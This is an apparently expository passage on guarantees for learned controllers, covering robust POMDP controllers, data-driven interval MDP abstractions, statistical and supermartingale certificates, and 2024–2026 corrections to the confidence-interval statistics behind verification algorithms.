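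The strategy is a controller with a fixed number of memory states and adjustable probabilities that determine which action it takes and how its memory changes. The algorithm alternates between two steps.

1. A formal verification method finds the model in the list in which the current controller does worst, and computes the controller's value there.
2. The algorithm changes the controller's probabilities in the direction that most improves its value in that model.

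Improving the controller for one model can make it worse in another, so the worst-case value may fall from one round to the next. The algorithm therefore returns the best controller from all rounds. It may miss a better one, because gradient methods can stop at a local optimum. But the reported value is the true worst case over the whole list of models, which a learned adversary like RARL's cannot guarantee.

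In a small example, an agent has to reach an exit while a wind pushes it south. An obstacle stands in one of three positions, and the agent can detect only whether the obstacle is in its current row. The researchers optimised a separate controller for each position, and each controller hit the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other positions. The robust controller needed only two memory states to locate the obstacle. Wherever the obstacle was, this controller's expected penalty was at most 2% of the penalty for one collision.

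Checking every model separately would be too slow for long lists, so Galesloot and colleagues use the parts the models share to build a compact description of the whole list, and check that instead. The method can handle lists of more than 100,000 POMDPs. In their experiments, it found controllers with better worst-case values than several baselines did, and these controllers also did better in models the search had not used.

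## Large and continuous systems, 2019 to 2026

A finite model needs a separate state for every combination of its variables' values, so each added variable multiplies the number of states. Verification researchers call this state explosion. To include continuous quantities such as position and speed, an engineer first has to divide them into ranges.

Suppose each variable has 20 ranges, the agent has five actions, and an action can move each variable to any of five ranges. For every transition, the program stores a lower and an upper limit, each of which takes up eight bytes.

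| Variables | States | Transitions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 50,000 | 0.8 MB |
| 4 | 160,000 | 500 million | 8 GB |
| 6 | 64 million | 5 trillion | 80 TB |

Each additional variable multiplies the memory by 100, because there are 20 times as many states and each action has five times as many successors.

A neural network avoids this table. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which reads six variables and scores five actions, has 4,933 adjustable numbers, and another variable adds only 64. RL can therefore still be used when the table no longer fits in memory, but the convergence proofs that rely on a table no longer apply. The trained network is also difficult to analyse. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues note in *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such a network is too large to include in a synthesis procedure.

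### From a continuous system to an interval MDP

One way to keep a guarantee is to replace the continuous system with a finite model that accounts for the detail it leaves out. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) builds an interval MDP from samples of the noise, without assuming a particular distribution. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems whose equations of motion are also unknown. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates the process.

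1. The tool divides the state space into boxes. Each box becomes a state of an interval MDP.
2. It runs a simulator from points in the boxes and records where each action leads.
3. It computes an interval for the probability of moving from each box to each other box.
4. It combines the interval MDP with an automaton for the goal and runs robust value iteration.
5. In the real system, the controller finds the box that contains the current state and takes the action chosen for that box and the current stage of the goal.

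Step 3 is the difficult one because a box contains infinitely many states and the samples start from only a few of them. The tool therefore needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far apart nearby states can move. If two states are a distance d apart, the same action and the same random disturbance must take them to states at most L × d apart.

Suppose an engineer divides a 100-metre corridor into one-metre boxes, and L is 1. A sample starts in the middle of a box and ends at 7.3 metres. A robot elsewhere in the same box starts at most 0.5 metres away, so the same disturbance would take it to between 6.8 and 7.8 metres. The sample therefore counts towards the upper limits of two boxes but towards the lower limit of neither. A Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, then allows for sampling error.

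*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that this widening can add transitions that never occur in the data. Their lower limit is zero, so nature can switch them on or off, which complicates solving the model.

The errors also add up across boxes. Suppose all 1,000 samples of an action overlap only the same two boxes. With an error probability of 0.001 for each limit, each of the other 98 boxes still has an upper limit of 0.0069. In the worst case, these probabilities add up, and the robot goes to the wrong place with probability 0.67. But the same data also give a lower limit of 0.993 on the probability that the robot reaches one of the two boxes. For this reason, Badings and colleagues also offer a two-layer model, which adds limits on the probability of reaching whole blocks of boxes.

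The lower bound also holds for the real system because the intervals cover every state in a box. The system may be at a different point in the box on each visit, so its transition probabilities can change between visits, which robust value iteration allows for. The bound holds with the confidence the user selected, provided that the simulator is accurate and L is large enough. Data alone cannot confirm that L is large enough, since the system might behave very differently between two sampled points. Badings and colleagues suggest choosing L using expert knowledge or worst-case reasoning, and note that estimating it from observations requires further assumptions about smoothness.

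### One distribution for each variable

Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce memory use by storing a separate distribution for each variable, as in a factored MDP. In the example with four variables, an action needs 4 × 5 = 20 intervals instead of 5⁴ = 625, and the total falls from 8 GB to about 0.26 GB. With six variables the total is still about 150 GB, because the method shortens the list of successors but keeps all 64 million states.

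Using fewer intervals can also tighten the bound. Suppose an action on two variables has 25 equally likely outcomes, and every interval has a half-width of 0.02. In the worst case, twelve probabilities fall by 0.02 and twelve others rise by 0.02, which shifts 0.24 of the probability. If each variable instead has a separate distribution over five values, at most 0.04 can shift in each distribution, or at most 0.08 in total.

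On five systems, including a pendulum and a planar robot with four variables, the method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP built from the same data. The guaranteed probability of success rose by up to 25 percentage points. The method requires independent noise in each variable. A gust that pushes a drone north and east at once would violate this, unless different coordinates separate the effects.

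### What 50,000 samples can guarantee

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, compared two ways of estimating the transition probabilities of a system with two variables. The system had to reach a small square within three steps while avoiding another area. Its noise had a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large jumps. The sample counts imply a grid of 100 boxes.

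The simpler method counts how often samples from one box end in another and uses Chebyshev's inequality to get an interval. At 95 per cent confidence, each interval had a half-width of 0.22 with 10,000 samples (100 per box) and 0.1 with 50,000.

These intervals are too wide to guarantee any positive probability of reaching the target from outside it. The noise spreads the system so widely that it enters any particular box with a probability of at most 1.6 per cent per step, so the lower limit for entering the target is 0 from every box. Much of this width comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If 8 of 500 samples reach the target, Chebyshev's interval runs from 0 to 0.116, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval with the same confidence runs from 0.007 to 0.031.

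The other method, kernel estimation, also uses each sample as evidence about nearby states. To predict where the system goes from a state, it gives more weight to samples that started close by and replaces each observed next state with a small bell curve. The area under the resulting curve over a target box is the estimated transition probability. The lowest and highest estimates across the starting box form the interval. The user doesn't have to supply a Lipschitz constant, because the method estimates how quickly the probability density changes with the starting state.

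Zhang and Soudjani prove that the estimates converge to the true probabilities. With n samples and d variables, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)). Halving the error takes 32 times as much data for two variables and 512 times as much for six, while halving the width of a Hoeffding interval takes four times as much.

The proof assumes that the starting states are independent and uniformly distributed, and that the density is smooth, with roughly known limits on its derivatives. It also covers only goals with a deadline, because the error bound grows with the number of steps. One part of the bound is the number of steps times the number of boxes times the error in each probability. With three steps and 100 boxes, each probability must be accurate to 0.00033 to keep this part below 0.1. Smaller boxes reduce the error from treating each box as one state, but increase this part of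 the bound.

The bounds also leave out terms that vanish only as n grows, so they do not give a strict guarantee for any particular data set. In the comparison, kernel estimation had much smaller errors than counting, but the researchers could measure those errors only because they knew the true system.

### Training first and checking afterwards

A designer can also train a strategy by any method and check it afterwards. The check then has to consider only one strategy, and a check by simulation doesn't need a grid.

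In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train a neural network by making random changes to its weights and moving them in the direction that improves its results. They first train it on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a series of disturbances, and then simulate it in new random scenarios. If it breaks a safety rule or earns less than a promised minimum reward, they add the failed scenarios to the training set and continue training. If it passes every test, they return it with a certificate that, with 99 per cent confidence, it fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios.

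For a single strategy, 459 passes in a row are enough for this certificate, but Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000. The extra tests help because the algorithm may check many candidates, and any bad one could pass by luck. A strategy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time passes 1,000 tests in a row with a probability of at most about 0.00004, so even a hundred such candidates would rarely produce a false certificate.

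They also checked 25 published RL strategies for simulated walking robots, testing only whether the robot stayed in a safe state, and six passed. Their own strategy for a humanoid robot passed with a guaranteed reward of 12,240, higher than the average rewards reported for the RL methods they compared. Training it took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to roughly 10,900 hours on a single core. The RL methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

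The humanoid's certificate allows a failure in one run out of a hundred, which is weaker than the claim by Curcio and colleagues that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 4.6 million successful runs in a row. The certificate applies only to the simulator, the chosen distribution of scenarios and runs of the tested length.

### Learned certificates

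A supermartingale certificate can give guarantees for runs of any length. It assigns each state a non-negative number, which must fall on average at every step until the agent reaches its goal. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. Similarly, if every unsafe state has a number at least 20 times that of the start state, the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.05.

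Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal, and a cliff lies six steps from the goal on the same side. Each move takes the robot one step closer with probability 0.8 and one step further away with probability 0.2. Assign the number 3^x to a position x steps from the goal. The average after one move is

0.8 × 3^(x−1) + 0.2 × 3^(x+1) = 0.87 × 3^x,

so the number falls by 13 per cent on average. It is 9 at the start and 729 at the cliff, 81 times as high. The robot therefore falls off with probability at most 1/81, or 1.2 per cent. It can't wander forever either, because the number falls by at least 0.4 on average at each step and can't go below zero. The robot thus reaches the goal with probability at least 98.8 per cent. The exact figure is 99.6.

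For complicated systems, a neural network can learn the function, and a verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold in every state. In a continuous space, the verifier can check a grid of points and use a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the states between them, but the number of points again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The verifier also needs to know the transition probabilities to calculate the average. In the example, the certificate works for any probability of a wrong move below 0.25. At 0.3 the number rises on average, so the certificate proves nothing, although the robot would still reach the goal 97 per cent of the time. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) note that CLAPS, a 2023 method that trains strategies together with such certificates, assumes known transitions.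 *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) covers reaching a goal with probability 1 when the transitions are unknown, and leaves goals that also require avoiding unsafe states to future work.

### Trained strategies under a synthesised plan

Delgrange and colleagues consider a building with a known map, in which each room is a large MDP with unknown probabilities. They use RL to learn how to cross a room and synthesis to plan the route.

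1. For each exit, RL trains a strategy that leaves the room that way while avoiding dangerous states. Neural networks simultaneously learn a small "latent" model that groups the room's states into a finite number of abstract ones. The strategy sees only the abstract states.
2. The program computes each strategy's discounted probability of success in the latent model.
3. It builds an MDP of the whole map. A state records which door the agent has just come through, an action chooses the next exit, and the transition probability is the value from step 2.
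4. It solves this MDP to get the plan.

If nine rooms form a three-by-three grid with a door between every pair of neighbours, there are 12 doors. The MDP in step 3 then has 24 states, one for each direction through each door, plus a failure state. Its size doesn't depend on how complicated the rooms are. The plan has to keep track of the entrance used because a strategy may be safe from one door and dangerous from another.

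The guarantee depends on how well the latent model predicts the room. The transition loss L_P measures the average difference between the predicted and the real probabilities of the next abstract state. For a single room, the error in the computed value is at most

L_P × (average episode length) / (1 − γ).

A similar bound applies to the whole building. It also includes the error in predicting where the agent starts in each room, and an unspecified constant. The bound holds only if training in each room covered the states that the agent visits under the plan.

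In the experiments, the upper bounds on L_P ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, and γ was 0.99. Even for a one-step episode, a loss of 0.32 gives an error bound of 32. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these controllers.

Part of the reason is how the program estimates the loss. It averages the probabilities that the latent model assigned to the observed next states and subtracts the result from 1. If a model correctly predicts two equally likely next states, the estimate is 0.5, although the true loss is 0. A high estimate can therefore come from a poor model or from a random environment.

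The evidence for the controllers is experimental. Delgrange and colleagues trained four strategies, one per direction, for a grid world and another four for the video game Doom. They reused these strategies without retraining when they added rooms or opponents. The values in the table are discounted.

| Environment | Rooms | Opponents | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
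|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 9 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 49 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

A standard deep RL algorithm had difficulty learning the nine-room grid world as a single task, so dividing it into rooms clearly helped. The predictions were close to the measured values in Doom, but the prediction for the nine-room grid world was about 43 times too high, so users could not rely on the latent model to predict the controller's performance there.

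## Correcting the statistics behind the guarantees, 2024 to 2026

Learned interval models, robust shields and data-driven abstractions all depend on confidence intervals for transition probabilities. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers corrected two faults in how verification algorithms computed these intervals. The intervals were too wide, so the algorithms needed more data than necessary. Many algorithms also recomputed the intervals until the result was precise enough, which invalidates the usual proof that the result is correct.

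### Clopper-Pearson intervals

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, so it doesn't use the fact that a transition either happens or doesn't. *What Are the Odds?*, released by Meggendorfer and colleagues in 2024 and published in 2025, recommends methods designed for yes-or-no data, including the Clopper-Pearson interval from 1934. If an event occurred k times in n tries, the interval's upper limit is the event probability at which the chance of k or fewer occurrences is exactly δ/2. The lower limit is the event probability at which the chance of k or more occurrences is exactly δ/2.

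Suppose someone throws a possibly loaded die five times and never gets a one. For δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's interval for the probability of a one is [0, 0.55]. The Clopper-Pearson interval is [0, 0.45], because if the probability were 0.45, the chance of five throws without a one would be 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05, which is δ/2.

With more data, the difference is largest for probabilities near 0 or 1. The table is for 100 tries and δ = 0.05.

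| Successes | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | [0.364, 0.636] | [0.398, 0.602] |
| 2 | [0, 0.156] | [0.002, 0.070] |

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that estimating one probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with the Clopper-Pearson interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval saves less in an MDP, where each transition gets only a tiny share of the allowed error probability. At δ = 0.00001, Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 1.25 times as many samples as Clopper-Pearson. Meggendorfer and colleagues found an average factor of 1.28 on their benchmark models.

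They also tested the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which did marginally better (1.29), and used it when they combined all their improvements. They state that it reaches the promised confidence for every true probability. Budde and colleagues, including all three of them, later listed it as unsound because it can fall slightly short of that confidence when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Clopper-Pearson is safer and needs almost the same number of samples.

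### Spending less of the error budget

A learner divides its total error probability, or error budget, among the transitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues use the structure of a grey-box model to leave out transitions that need no interval.

- An action with one possible successor needs no estimate. With two successors, one interval is enough, because the other probability is one minus the first.
- States from which the agent can make sure of reaching the goal, or can never reach it, have known values.
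- Inside an end component, only the actions that leave it matter.
- If only one transition leads into a state, the learner can estimate the probability of passing through that state to each successor directly, instead of estimating two probabilities and multiplying them.

Giving each transition a larger share of the error budget saves relatively few samples on its own. Suppose a model has 10,000 transitions and an error budget of 0.1. If the learner can leave out 9,900 of them, each remaining transition gets a share a hundred times as large, but this reduces the number of samples required by Hoeffding's inequality by only 38 per cent. The larger savings probably come from leaving out the intervals for the other transitions, since a probability that doesn't matter can't then widen the bounds on the value.

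In their main test, Meggendorfer and colleagues simulated a fixed number of runs and computed bounds with the old method. They then counted how many of the same runs the improved method needed for bounds at least as tight. The table gives five of the nine results, all for models of network protocols.

| Model | Gap between bounds | Runs, old method | Runs, improved method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
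| zeroconf, with deadline | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |
| zeroconf | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
| csma | 0.11 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 |
| wlan, with deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |
| firewire | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |

The paper reports savings of up to two orders of magnitude, but the median ratio is 14. In the wlan model with a deadline, the bounds are so far apart that neither method gives a useful answer.

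### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

The data in this test were fixed in advance. An agent that can collect more data usually continues until its bounds are close enough together. In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues showed that stopping this way undermines the guarantee.

Their example has four states. The only action in the start state leads to a second state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. The only action in the second state leads to the goal, so the value of the start state is p. The agent keeps sampling and recomputing its confidence interval for p until the interval is narrower than ε. A 95 per cent interval contains p with probability 95 per cent if the number of samples is fixed beforehand, but here that number can depend on the results.

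Suppose the agent uses 90 per cent Clopper-Pearson intervals and stops at a width of 0.1. After 29 failures in a row, the interval is [0, 0.098] and the agent stops. If half the tries succeed, it needs about 290 tries before it stops. So an unlucky run of failures can end the sampling before later tries correct the estimate. Budde and colleagues had already calculated in 2024 that intervals used in this way are sometimes correct less often than promised.

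Hoeffding's interval works better in this small model. Unless the interval is cut off at 0 or 1, its width depends only on the number of tries, so the agent can work out in advance when to stop. In a larger MDP, the gap between the bounds also depends on which states the agent reached and how often each action succeeded, so the agent's stopping point again depends on the data.

Suilen and colleagues' method can also stop automatically once the robust value passes a threshold, which can be worse. If the best achievable probability is 0.59 and the threshold is 0.60, every automatic stop is an error, because a correct lower bound cannot exceed 0.59. Each check is another chance to make that error. If each interval is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 8 per cent after two equally spaced checks, 19 per cent after ten and 37 per cent after a hundred.

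### The law of the iterated logarithm

With unlimited checks, an error becomes certain. After n tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√n, but larger deviations keep occurring. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the share of heads will come arbitrarily close to a distance of

√(ln ln n / (2n))

from 0.5 infinitely often. The half-width of Hoeffding's interval is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). Both formulas contain 1/√n, but ln ln n grows without limit while ln(2/δ) stays the same. Sooner or later, the interval will therefore miss the true value. Kueffner and colleagues prove this for all intervals that contain the observed frequency and shrink at the usual rate, including Clopper-Pearson intervals, provided that δ is small enough.

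The law guarantees the error only in the long run. For δ = 0.05, ln ln n does not exceed ln(2/δ) until after e^40 (about 2 × 10^17) tosses, although the interval may well miss the true value much earlier.

A wrong interval does harm only if the agent stops while it is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues describe a case where this happens. Suppose the agent has hardly tried the action in the second state, so its interval for that action is still [0, 1]. The bounds on the value are then 0 and U, where U is the upper limit for p, and the agent stops when U falls below ε. If ε equals p, the agent can stop only when U is below the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this will eventually happen, so the final bounds are certain to be wrong.

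This case is contrived, because it requires ε to match an unknown probability and the agent to neglect an action on the way to the goal. A grey-box agent would also know that the second state always leads to the goal, though Kueffner and colleagues note that a tiny chance of failure there would remove this objection. They found no case in which existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because the inequality is so conservative. They therefore refute the proofs but do not show that any published bound was wrong.

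### Six invalid proofs and what survives

Kueffner and colleagues list six papers whose correctness proofs fail because the algorithms use the whole error budget again at every check:

- Weininger, Grover and colleagues (2021), on games about tracking the flow of information
- Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), on long-run average reward
- Suilen and colleagues (2022), on robust anytime learning
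- Baier and colleagues (2023), on synthesis with limited sampling
- *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023)
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), on temporal-logic goals

Two of the four critics had worked on these papers themselves. Maximilian Weininger co-wrote the first and Patrick Wienhöft the fourth.

The bounds are still valid if the user decides beforehand how often to try each action and computes them only once. Fixing only the number of runs is not always enough. If the agent chooses actions based on earlier results, as in Baier and colleagues' algorithm, the number of times it tries each action still depends on the data.

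The 2022 and 2023 experiments also remain useful as measurements of how well the learned strategies performed. Linearly updating intervals lose no PAC guarantee because they never had one. The 2019 algorithm in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* divides its budget among rounds, so its proof still holds, but Kueffner and colleagues found that the published program did not divide the budget properly.

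For a single probability, Budde and colleagues offer a simple fix. Clopper-Pearson intervals are widest when half the tries succeed, so a program can calculate how many samples that case needs and compute the interval once. The 9,701 samples from the earlier example are always enough, but about 500 would do if the event occurred once in a hundred tries. Alternatively, a program can use part of its error budget for a rough estimate and then calculate how many more samples it needs.

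Budde and colleagues also surveyed statistical model checkers that simulate systems without choices. Of the ten that let the user set the precision, only two used a sound method by default. Calculating sample sizes in advance works well for these tools but is awkward for an agent that decides where to sample as it learns.

### Spreading the error budget over time

An agent that checks repeatedly can give each check its own share of the error budget. In the 2019 algorithm, each share is half the previous one, so if the agent checks after every 100 tries of an action, Hoeffding's interval never gets narrower than ±0.059.

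Kueffner and colleagues also test shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th check. The first check gets 61 per cent of the budget and the second 15 per cent. The twentieth gets about 0.15 per cent, compared with about 0.0001 per cent under halving. With these shares, the intervals shrink towards zero even when the checks are equally spaced.

Both schemes treat each check as a separate experiment, although most of the data were already used in the previous check. A confidence sequence uses this overlap. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and several later constructions use the same betting argument as supermartingale certificates.

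To build such a sequence, imagine a separate gambler for each candidate probability q, starting with one coin. Before each try, the gambler predicts the chance of success from the earlier results. After the try, the gambler's money is multiplied by

(predicted probability of what happened) / (its probability under q).

If q is the true probability, the game is fair, so the gambler's chance of ever holding more than 1/δ coins is at most δ. The agent therefore rules out q as soon as that happens. The remaining candidates form the interval, which the agent may check after every try, and it may stop at any time.

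For the five throws without a one, with δ = 0.1, the agent can test the candidate q = 0.6. A simple prediction for the chance of a one is (ones so far + 1)/(throws so far + 2). It gives the five failures probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, while q gives each of them 0.4. The gambler holds 7.8 coins after four throws and 16.3 after five, which is more than 1/δ = 10, so the agent rules out 0.6. The full interval is [0, 0.56], only slightly wider than Hoeffding's [0, 0.55], which holds for one sample size chosen in advance.

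The table compares the half-widths for an action that succeeds in half its tries, with a total error probability of 0.1. The first three methods use Hoeffding's inequality.

| Tries | One check, fixed in advance | Every 100 tries, halving | Every 100 tries, shares of 1/i² | Betting, after every try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
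| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.059 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

In an MDP, the agent divides its budget once among all state-action pairs and runs a confidence sequence for each pair. It can then update its value estimates after every step, without rebuilding and solving the whole interval model. The sampling strategy also gets better estimates sooner, so the agent spends less time on actions that no longer matter.

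### Testing the value directly

An action with many successors normally needs an interval for each successor's probability, and these intervals share the action's part of the budget. But value iteration uses only the average value of the next state. In their value test, Kueffner and colleagues therefore bet against whole distributions instead of single probabilities, and look for the lowest and highest average value among the distributions not ruled out.

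This search is easier than it sounds. The distribution with the lowest average gives each successor r a probability proportional to

(number of visits to r) / (η + V(r)),

where V(r) is the successor's value. The program only has to find the number η, which it can do by repeatedly halving a search range. A smaller η moves more probability to the successors with low values.

Suppose an action led 30 times to a state worth 0, 40 times to one worth 5 and 30 times to one worth 10. With δ = 0.1 and a prediction rule like the one for the die, η is about 7.1. The worst remaining distribution is roughly 0.46, 0.36 and 0.19, which gives a lower bound of 3.67 on the average value. Separate betting intervals for the three probabilities, each allowed a third of the total error probability, give a lower bound of only 3.51.

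In tests on randomly generated distributions, the value test was always among the most precise methods. It sometimes gave tighter bounds than Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the entire budget on a single check, because it does not estimate each probability separately.

### Where the fiftyfold saving comes from

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models. They report 320 combinations of model and method, although their detailed tables list 15 models, which would make 300. They ran each combination ten times, with a limit of two minutes per run, and counted the samples needed to reach a chosen precision. A method's score is the average factor by which it needed more samples than the best method on each model. (They use the geometric mean and count a timeout as twice the worst result.)

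In the table, "older pipeline" means collecting a batch of runs, computing all intervals and then solving the interval MDP.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| 2019 algorithm, reimplemented | 50 |
| Older pipeline, Hoeffding, halving | 22 |
| Older pipeline, Hoeffding, shares of 1/i² | 6.8 |
| Older pipeline, Clopper-Pearson, shares of 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Updates after every step, Clopper-Pearson, shares of 1/i² | 2.1 |
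| Updates after every step, betting on single probabilities | 1.5 |
| Updates after every step, value test | 1.3 |

The advertised fiftyfold saving comes from comparing the reimplemented 2019 algorithm with whichever method did best on each model. The 2019 algorithm needed about 38 times as many samples as the value test, and the best variant of the older pipeline needed about 4.5 times as many.

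Much of the improvement has little to do with new statistics. The 2019 algorithm collects batches a thousand times as large as the other pipeline variants and samples differently, and these two differences together account for a factor of about 2.3. Replacing halving with shares of 1/i² and changing the schedule of batch sizes gives another factor of 3.2. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson gives a factor of only 1.15. Updating after every step gives a factor of 2.8, and the value test a further 1.6. Confidence sequences are not always better than the older pipeline. One based on Hoeffding's inequality scored 11, worse than three of the pipeline's variants.

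The savings also vary widely between models. On evade, which has 613 states, the value test needed about 317,000 samples, the best older variant 3.8 million and the 2019 algorithm 10 million. On the csma protocol, the corresponding numbers were about 21,000, 27,000 and 390,000. The value test ran out of time on a random grid with 1,000 states. If that model were excluded, the test's score would be 1.1.

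Some of the precision targets were very loose. The bounds had to be within 0.05 of each other in seven models, but a gap of 0.7 was enough in one wireless network model and 0.9 in another. The results for those two models show which method reaches loose bounds soonest, but may not predict which would be best for tight bounds.

Every method could process thousands of updates per second, so the extra computation hardly matters when each sample comes from a slow simulator or a real machine. Kueffner and colleagues recommend the value test for such cases. If samples take very little time to generate and total running time matters more, they suggest a betting sequence with a closed formula, which scored 1.8. They want to make the value test faster and more numerically stable.
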